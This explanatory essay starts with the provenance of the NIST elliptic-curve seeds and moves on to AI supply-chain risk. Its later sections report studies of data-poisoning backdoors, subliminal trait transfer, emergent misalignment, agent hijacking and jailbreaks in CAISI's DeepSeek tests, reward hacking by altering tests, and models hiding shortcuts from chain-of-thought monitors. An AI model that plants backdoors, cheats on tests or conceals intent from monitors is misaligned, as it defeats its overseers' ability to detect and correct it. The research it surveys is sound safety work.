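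The disclosures made it reasonable to re-examine other numbers from the same agency, though they were not evidence of any particular weakness in the curves. Slashdot's *Are the NIST Standard Elliptic Curves Back-doored?*, published the same month, suggested re-evaluating all of NIST's elliptic-curve cryptography unless somebody could explain the seeds.

### How large a secret weakness would have to be

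Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, argued that the suspicion was far-fetched. If the NSA could try 2^48 seeds (about 280 trillion), it would need a weakness affecting at least one curve in 2^48 to expect a success. There are about 2^257 possible curves of P-256's size, so about 2^209 of them would be weak. Koblitz and Menezes thought it highly unlikely that researchers would have missed such a large family since 1997. The US government also used these curves for classified messages, so choosing a weak curve would have put those messages at risk if anyone else found the flaw.

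Bernstein and Lange argued that a family of weak curves is not easy to detect just because it is large. Researchers find weak curves by studying possible attacks, "not by Geiger counters", and most people with the right skills have been busy with other problems. In 2017 they also described how an attacker could exploit a much smaller family. Mathematical maps called isogenies connect curves that have the same number of points. An attacker who finds such a map can move the problem from a sound curve to a weak one and solve it there, so the published curve only needs to have the same number of points as some weak curve.

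*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a version of the attack in which the attacker can choose from 2^70 seeds and knows of 2^61 weak curves, which makes 2^131 possible pairs. The number of points on a curve of this size can take only about 2^130 values, so at least one seed will probably produce a curve with the same number of points as a weak one. Koblitz and Menezes replied that the search was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997, while Bernstein and Lange put its cost at about a tenth of the agency's annual budget. Nobody could resolve the dispute by studying the curves, since it was about what the NSA knew and could afford. Bernstein designed a rival curve, Curve25519, but that doesn't affect whether his arithmetic is right.

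### The joke that nobody could find

In September 2014 Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had supplied the curves, to ask about the seeds. Solinas replied that the agency had made them by hashing a humorous message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but that he could not remember the exact words. He regretted forgetting them, because they would have proved the NSA's innocence.

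Bernstein and Lange deny that tracing the numbers to a hashed request for a raise would have removed suspicion. Such a request can name different colleagues, begin with "please", end in an exclamation mark or be all in capitals. There are far more than a billion such messages, and someone looking for a weak curve could hash them as easily as random numbers. An explanation removes suspicion only to the extent that it limits what the designer could have tried.

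Solinas died in early 2023. That October Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the original messages, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. Several people hashed large numbers of jokes and found nothing.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, announced on 16 October 2026 that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock, not from a joke. According to Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), an Anthropic employee had given the problem to an internal version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the supposed joke, and the model solved it in less than half an hour.

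*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) explains the method. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used a generator from a standard 1990s software library, and searched the seeds for traces of it. In some seeds for another type of curve, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times, but it always happens with a generator called lrand48. That generator stores a 48-bit number, and at each step it multiplies the number by one constant, adds another and keeps the last 48 bits. The calculation can be reversed, so once Claude had recovered the stored number behind a seed, it could step back to the start of the run. It did this for the seeds of all five main NIST curves, but it could not trace the seed of B-163, a curve of the other type.

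Every run for the five main NIST curves began with a clock reading between May 1997 and April 1998. The program then took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a seed, and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. For P-256, the clock reading was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate went into the standard.

Valsorda wrote his own program to do the same thing, and it produced the published seeds. A coincidence is practically impossible, because the generator stores only 48 bits and so can produce at most 2^48 of the 2^160 possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among them is about one in 2^112. Such a predictable generator would be unsafe for making secret keys, but the seeds are public anyway.

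### How much freedom the clock leaves

Someone at the NSA could still have tried many clock readings. Valsorda assumes that the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting point. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so this gives about a billion options, or "barely 30 bits of freedom". The isogeny method needs 2^70 seeds, so this limit rules it out.

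The simpler search is harder to rule out, because a billion options are just enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in a billion. But by Koblitz and Menezes's reasoning, about 2^227 curves of P-256's size would have to be weak, and researchers would have to have missed them all for more than 25 years. The story also makes little sense as a deception, because the NSA would have disguised its choice as the output of a clock-started generator and then never mentioned the generator, while its own employee told people about a joke. Cook (2026) writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that Anthropic showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor". That is slightly too strong, but a backdoor is now much less plausible.

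Nobody has explained why the program passed over several candidates that would have worked, including the 876th in the run that produced P-256. Valsorda found no explanation that fitted well, though he mentions a bug that rejected good curves half the time as one possibility. Choosing between two curves would have given a cheat very little freedom to rig the result. Nobody knows how the NSA chose most of the base points either, but this matters less. Bernstein and Lange show that if one base point were weak, an attacker could use it to break all the others on the same curve, so a dishonest choice of base point would gain nothing in ordinary use.

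Although the NIST curves have not changed, Valsorda now recommends them over Curve25519, partly because of new evidence about their provenance and partly because of better software and formulas. Anthropic told users they didn't need to do anything, since most researchers already trusted the curves. Bernstein and Lange always saw a larger practical problem in how easily programmers make mistakes when using them. In 2020, attackers could sign malicious programs under Microsoft's key because Windows let a certificate supply its own base point, a mistake unrelated to the seeds.

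### Constants that come with an explanation

Scott had proposed in 1999 that the numbers be taken from the digits of π. Nobody can choose what those digits are, so a designer who uses them seems to have had no chance to cheat. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers, after the magician's gesture. In 2005 a group called Brainpool published curves whose seeds came from π and the mathematical constant e by a fixed procedure.

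Although the digits of a constant are fixed, a designer still chooses whether to use π or the square root of 2, which of several hash functions to apply, and how to get a second seed if the first one fails. Each decision looks innocent, but thirty independent yes-or-no decisions give more than a billion combinations. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), by Bernstein, Lange and six colleagues, showed how to generate more than a billion curves in the Brainpool style, each with a similar claim to be above suspicion. The group computed over a million of them.

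A stricter approach is to publish the requirements first and then choose the fastest curve that meets them, which is roughly how Bernstein arrived at Curve25519. Even then, the group could reach hundreds of different curves by starting from different but reasonable requirements.

| How the designer chose the numbers | Roughly how many options a dishonest designer could try |
|---|---|
| A seed with no explanation | As many as the designer's computers could handle |
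| A generator started from the clock in 1997 or 1998 | About a billion |
| Digits of π and e, as with Brainpool | More than a billion |
| The fastest curve that meets stated requirements | Hundreds |

By this measure, the NSA's careless-looking method left about as much room for cheating as Brainpool's careful one. Brainpool's users had an explanation from the start, but users of the NIST curves waited 26 years for one.

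Hashing published seeds did not fully rule out a backdoor in the curves, but it would have almost completely ruled one out in Dual_EC_DRBG. If the designers had produced P and Q this way, nobody could have known k, even by trying a billion seeds.

### When a missing explanation is a reason for doubt

Unexplained numbers can also be good ones. In the 1970s IBM and the NSA chose certain tables in DES, an earlier encryption standard, without explaining how, and critics suspected a backdoor. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new method of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. One of IBM's designers later confirmed that his team had known about the method and had chosen the tables to withstand it. IBM and the NSA had kept their reasons secret to avoid revealing the attack.

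A missing explanation does not show that anything is wrong. How much it should worry users depends on what the designer could have hidden and how hard that would have been. With Dual_EC_DRBG, anyone who chose the points could have kept k, without any secret mathematics or any risk that a test would expose it. Users had good reason to drop it in 2007, long before there was evidence that anyone had cheated, because the same standard offered other suitable generators. A backdoor in the curves would have required a mathematical discovery that nobody else has made in a quarter of a century. It was reasonable to keep using them, or to prefer a curve with a better explanation when one was available.

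A designer who refuses to explain a choice when doing so would be easy invites suspicion, especially if the designer's job includes breaking codes. The NSA's explanation would have fitted on a single page of the standard, since it needed only the name of the generator and five clock readings. But the NSA seems to have lost its record of the seeds rather than hidden it, and people lose records of honest work as easily as records of dishonest work.

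## Poisoned training data and models of uncertain origin

The seeds behind the NIST curves were only 20 bytes each, yet it took 26 years for anyone to explain where they came from. A developer may train a large language model on trillions of words, many written by strangers on the internet and some by other AI models, and nobody could account for them all. Researchers therefore give a model a known history, for example by planting a few documents in its training data, and check whether this changes the model's behaviour in ways that ordinary tests would miss.

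### Backdoors from 250 documents

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider can try to poison a model by publishing documents online. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed was nearly the same for all the models they tested, regardless of size. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

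The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every set-up three times, which made 72 models.

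The researchers judged whether an attack had worked by measuring how much less predictable a model's text became when the trigger appeared. On their scale, a rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If the attack had required 0.1%, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

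In fine-tuning, when developers further train a finished base model on a smaller set of chosen examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Here the backdoor made a model obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack still needed about as many poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

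Reading a sample of the training data would probably not expose such an attack. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model learned from roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Testing the finished model is no easier, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. The chance that a test catches the defect, d in the earlier formula, is therefore close to zero.

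These experiments do not show that any model on sale has a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training, which might remove a backdoor planted earlier, and they describe previous findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. However, Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that more clean data can make poisoned data more effective in small models. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a complicated behaviour, or for a model with far more than 13 billion weights.

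### Traits that travel through lists of numbers

A poisoned document looks odd to a person who reads it, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the training data contains nothing odd.

Researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning, although the training data never mentioned owls.

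More worrying traits spread in the same way. In another experiment the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to act against the wishes of its developers and users. Although the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output, nearly 10% of the student's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. The effect also occurred when teachers wrote code or worked through mathematical problems. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that later researchers found backdoors and abilities can also pass from teacher to student.

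Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation, simplified here. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights plus a small change v, which gave the teacher the trait. On any task, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jv, where J measures how strongly each weight affects each output on that task. If the student learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJv. The dot product of two changes is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The dot product of the student's change with v is proportional to |Jv|², which can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. The task can be about anything, including numbers. But the two models must start from the same weights, because otherwise J differs between them and this result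 is no longer guaranteed.

This is the most important of the experiments for judging AI systems by their history. With melamine or oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, the fault was in the material, and chemists found it once they knew what to look for. A list of numbers from an owl-loving model is an ordinary list of numbers. Training on it may have no effect on an unrelated model and still change one that shares the teacher's base. Someone who has read every line of the training data can therefore still learn something from knowing which model wrote it.

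### Whether the two models must be related

If only closely related models could pass on traits in this way, a developer could avoid the problem by using data from an unrelated model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that traits pass only between models with the same starting weights. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose developers published details of their training.

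As in the original experiment, biased teachers wrote number sequences and students trained on them. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the bias. The researchers counted a student as a clear case if it was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control was.

| How the Pythia teacher and the student were related | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
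|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Each of these results was statistically significant, so the effect does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them does make a large difference in Pythia, where the typical effect between unrelated models was small, although the largest increase between models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

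Having a different base model from the teacher gave students less protection in a second kind of training, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next word. Students again acquired the teacher's preference, and those that shared its base model did not consistently acquire it more readily. In further experiments with larger models and other model families, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The preference passes on partly because a teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a higher probability even where the text hasn't mentioned one. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, the effect fell sharply. They point out that developers increasingly use this kind of training.

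Most of their experiments used a model with only 160 million weights, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. These results don't show that a leading model could pick up a dangerous goal from an unrelated one this easily.

Testing a teacher model for bias may not show how much of that bias it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that said people loved bears, putting the statements at the start of each document for some teachers and at the end for others. The two kinds of teacher were about equally biased when tested, but those trained with the statements at the start passed on much less of the bias. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as the preference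 it expresses.

Testing the student is also difficult, because a tester has to know what to ask. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes experiments with 30 colours in which a student could become more likely to name a colour related to its teacher's favourite. A test for the favourite colour itself could miss this. The relevant history may also go back more than one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly.

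Computers may be able to find traces that a human reader would miss. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A program could look for unusual frequencies, but it would need numbers from a normal version of the same model for comparison. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports a way to identify a trait from the changes in the student's weights, using the base model as a reference and without seeing the training data. Such methods could greatly reduce the need to know a dataset's full history, but users must still know which base model the student came from.

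### Bad code and hostile advice

Training on a narrow task can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. For example, it gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

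The insecure code alone did not explain the change. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, a model trained on those examples learned to write the same code, but its other behaviour stayed normal. The change apparently depended on the model seeming to deceive the user. A buyer who knew only that the training data included insecure code could not have told which of the two models was safe.

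A hidden defect of this kind is easier to find than a backdoor, since a tester who asks enough general questions will notice hostile answers. But the developer of a coding assistant may test only the code it writes. Betley and colleagues also made a version that behaved badly only when a trigger was present. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model almost perfectly safe.

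The effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried, and even the altered GPT-4o answered most questions normally. Developers also don't usually train assistants to write insecure code on purpose, although a careless one might buy a dataset full of it. Screening the data offers only partial protection, because *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

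### What a signature on a model proves

If a model's history matters this much, buyers need a reliable record of it. Model signing partly meets this need by using the same kind of digital signatures for model weights that publishers already use for software. The publisher uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the weight file's exact contents, then signs the fingerprint. If somebody changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. This protects a buyer from a copy that a third party has altered, even though nobody can interpret the weights themselves.

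A publisher can sign claims about how it trained a model as well as the model file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed claims, similar to software attestations, that would identify the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software and chips, the main settings, and when training started and ended. Each claim would include the fingerprint of the model it describes, so nobody could attach a good record to a different model. Other claims would cover the release, such as whether the download includes code that runs when someone opens it. An organisation would check all the claims automatically, then admit the model to its systems, block it, or hold it for a person to examine.

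Their paper proposes such a check, but they had not yet measured how well it would work. They accept that, as with other software, checking that a file is intact can't rule out a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a signed record would have listed the right dataset, but that dataset included the 250 poisoned documents.

AI developers also lack software makers' best check, which is to build the product again and compare the two files. Retraining a large model would cost as much as training it the first time, and it would usually produce different weights because training involves random choices and small variations between machines. A buyer must therefore take a signed account of training largely on the signer's word.

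### Bills of materials for AI

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other six G7 countries issued it jointly, in collaboration with the European Commission. The guidance describes 50 items in seven groups, which cover the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security measures and its performance.

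The entries on models and datasets are the most useful to a buyer worried about a model's history. A model's entry should give its fingerprint, producers, known weaknesses and lineage, including any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. A dataset's entry should give the data's source and describe how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. If a computer generated the data, the entry should describe the method.

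As with XZ Utils, these entries would help most after someone discovers a fault. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, an organisation with accurate lists could identify every system it runs that was built on that model. Without lineage records, it might never identify them, because a model's name may not show which model it was derived from.

Subliminal learning exposes a weakness in the guidance. The lineage entry should name any model that the developer deliberately used as a teacher. But a developer who buys a ready-made set of exercises could honestly describe how the seller generated them without naming the model that wrote them. The evidence from Cloud and from Tang suggests that the model's name is the most useful fact to have. A stricter list would require it for every generated dataset.

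The guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. Anyone compiling a list who lacks certain details, such as the model's version or fingerprint, can enter them as unknown. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on such lists until July 2025, liked many of the groups but called them "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The G7 group accepts that a list is not enough and recommends connecting it to tools that search for known vulnerabilities.

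Records can also be wrong without any dishonesty. Tang and colleagues wanted to compare models that had started from different random weights, and a public collection called PolyPythia included models described that way. The team found that these models had not used different starting weights, so they had to train new ones. PolyPythia was made for studying how training conditions affect a model, so its makers had good reason to get this detail right. A company with less interest in accuracy will probably make more mistakes.

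Even a complete and accurate bill of materials doesn't show that a model is trustworthy, because the reader has to know which entries are dangerous. Before 2025, an expert who saw 6,000 examples of insecure code in one would have expected the model to write insecure code, but hardly anyone would have expected it to praise the enslavement of humanity. A list of number sequences wouldn't have worried anyone. The record becomes more useful as researchers learn what to look for, so it is worth keeping even when its entries seem harmless.

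### A rule to buy American

Few buyers have the time to study a model's lineage, and some use its country of origin instead. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, released a draft contract clause on AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It would prohibit foreign systems, including any AI components that non-US entities manufactured, developed or controlled.

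The word "components" made the rule broad. A company that fine-tuned a Chinese base model would presumably have broken it, even if the company did all its own work in Texas. It is less clear whether the rule covered training data generated by a foreign model. To enforce the rule strictly, GSA would have needed the kind of lineage record that the G7 guidance describes.

The same draft gave the government the right to test any system at any time with its own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities. GSA therefore did not treat American origin as proof of quality, but a foreign system could not have qualified by passing the tests.

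Industry strongly resisted the draft, and GSA published a substantially revised version in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Companies still objected, and the possible exclusion of open-source AI was a major concern for Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other large firms, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). These companies sell AI products or the chips that run them, so they had a commercial interest in a looser rule.

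GSA then issued a final clause, effective 19 October 2026, as a "class deviation", which works as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal regulation. The clause still contains terms on origin, ownership and foreign control, but contractors do not have to impose them on suppliers of a "fully open model". The weights, code and datasets of such a model must be available for public inspection, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) notes that the exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights. Many of the best-known Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, are in this group.

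### What tests of DeepSeek leave for the label to add

Another part of the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested DeepSeek's models directly. CAISI belongs to NIST, the agency that published the elliptic curves. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the center's first results, from 2025, in which the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

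CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by placing malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. In a later evaluation, CAISI (2025) scored models by the average percentage of the party's talking points they agreed with when asked about them.

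CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, so it is not neutral. But anyone can download the weights of these models and repeat the tests, so outsiders can check CAISI's conclusions far more easily than they could check the NSA's assurances about its seeds. CAISI's results also go out of date as new models come out. In April 2026, it tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and judged its capabilities to be about eight months behind the frontier.

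Once a buyer knows how often a model shows the faults that CAISI measured, such as obeying planted instructions, knowing that its developer is in Hangzhou adds very little. If the next DeepSeek model resisted hijacking better than its American rivals, a buyer who cared about hijacking should prefer it. The evidence on generic drugs supported the same conclusion, since facts about a particular factory were a better guide than its country.

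Knowing a model's origin can still help testers decide what to test. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that a DeepSeek model wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time, but about 27% when the request mentioned that the program was for Tibet. An ordinary coding test would not mention Tibet. Knowing where the model came from gave testers a reason to do so, just as knowing where a soybean's new gene came from led scientists to test it for nut allergens. CrowdStrike had no evidence that anyone intended the increase, and suggested that it might be a case of emergent misalignment, a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

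The strongest argument for the label is that a model may have faults that no test is likely to find. A government can put pressure on companies within its reach, and CAISI's tests would probably miss a deliberate backdoor like the ones Souly and colleagues created. When tests have almost no chance of finding a fault, anything that makes the fault more likely deserves attention. A hostile government's power over a developer plausibly does, though how much is a matter of judgement. CAISI's headline findings concern measurable weaknesses and do not include a planted backdoor.

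The label is nonetheless a poor way to screen for this danger. Anyone can publish 250 documents, and American developers collect text from the same internet as Chinese ones. What the label implies about risk also depends on the buyer. Dual_EC_DRBG was an American standard, but that gave a foreign government that feared the NSA no reason to trust it. How the buyer uses the model matters too. If an agency sends its documents to a service in China, the Chinese authorities may be able to obtain them however well the model behaves. Running the downloaded weights on the agency's own computers without an internet connection largely removes that risk.

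A government may also want to support its own industry, or refuse on principle to pay a company that serves an authoritarian state. These can be legitimate reasons to buy an American model, but they are not evidence that the model is safer, and tests of DeepSeek cannot support or refute them.

GSA and CAISI have since agreed to work together, and according to NIST, CAISI will help evaluate AI when agencies buy it through USAi, a GSA programme. Better tests at that stage would let agencies rely less on the country label. GSA's exception for fully open models follows similar reasoning, because a buyer who can inspect the training data and code has less need to guess about them from the developer's nationality. But someone has to do the inspection, and if another model wrote part of the data, the inspector will also need to know which one.

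## Training errors that exposed models' reasoning to the reward signal

A developer can accidentally damage the evidence about its own model. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2026 Anthropic and Google disclosed that they had unintentionally let the reward signal act on the chain of thought in some of their training. Such a mistake may make misbehaviour harder to detect even if it doesn't change how the model behaves.

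### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass tests may score well by altering the tests, or by writing code that recognises them and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Someone who sees only the finished program may not notice, but the chain of thought often reveals it because the model has written down what it is about to do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second model to read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on programming tasks. They found that this can catch far more reward hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the second model is weaker than the one it monitors.

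Whether a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour depends on how the developer trained the model. If nothing in training scores the reasoning, the model gains nothing by making it look innocent. If the program that calculates the reward also penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can score better by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Training rewards both equally if the shortcut itself goes undetected. Baker and colleagues found that penalising suspicious reasoning could improve performance for a while, but did not remove all the misbehaviour and could teach a model to hide its intent. They advised against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of advanced models.

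If training has rewarded a model for reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct, the absence of such signs is no longer a reliable test of the model. Similarly, a bank can learn something by reading its traders' private notes for hints of fraud, but it learns much less once it pays a bonus for notes that mention nothing improper, even if every trader is honest. The model's reasoning may read the same with or without that reward, so a reader has to know how the model was trained to decide how much to rely on it.

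### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's policy was not to train models against their chains of thought, but it listed two exceptions. The first was that some training examples came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected them had access to the reasoning. The second was a technical error that gave the scoring program access to the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts, and each attempt is called an episode.

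The error affected about 8% of the episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

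This was not the first such mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collected the known cases ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). A separate error had earlier exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4 was also affected, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid the practice. In the comments, readers added the later models Opus 4.7, where the error affected 7.8% of episodes, and Opus 4.8, where the share was much smaller.

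Anthropic's new risk report, published in August, put the share at 2.7% or more for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a news item carried by the brokerage Webull. New controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other failures from the same document, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Webull's item explains that a bug led Mythos 5 to learn some bad behaviours when it should only have learned to flag them, and that Anthropic fixed this during training.

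### Google's small training run

Anthropic could not say what effect its error had, but Google has measured the effect of a similar one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

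During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone tracking only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

The formula for a passed test can be used to estimate how much weaker clean-looking reasoning became as evidence. Suppose 10% of solutions were shortcuts at the start, and a monitor caught every shortcut the reasoning mentioned. Then 1.2% of solutions with clean-looking reasoning would have been shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, to 12.6% of solutions, and the reasoning didn't mention 36.4% of them, that share would have risen to 5.0%. The 10% is an assumption, but for any fairly low starting rate the share would have grown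 about fourfold.

Google also examined a comparable run from after it had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise in hacking, because a model may find more shortcuts as training goes on even if nothing grades its reasoning.

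Anthropic's error may not have had the same size of effect as Google's penalty, which targeted shortcuts and so directly rewarded the model for not mentioning them. Anthropic's scoring programs may have had no such rule. Keeping the reward away from the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models with a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. With this setting, a model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

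### Whether the error changed Anthropic's models

One reader of the Redwood post argued that the exposure could not have done any harm, because a task such as editing a spreadsheet is scored on whether the model completed it, so the scoring program would not need to consider the reasoning. Another replied that developers often use a second model to do the scoring, and that it would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account supports the reply. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which estimate how good people would consider an answer, and Anthropic accepts that this "would have applied some supervision to chains-of-thought".

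The available evidence on the size of the effect is inconclusive. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret second task without a monitor noticing. When the chain of thought was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for previous models. Anthropic calls this a "modest but notable" improvement in controlling what the reasoning contains. But Opus 4.6 had been through the same faulty training, and Mythos Preview is generally more capable, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the error.

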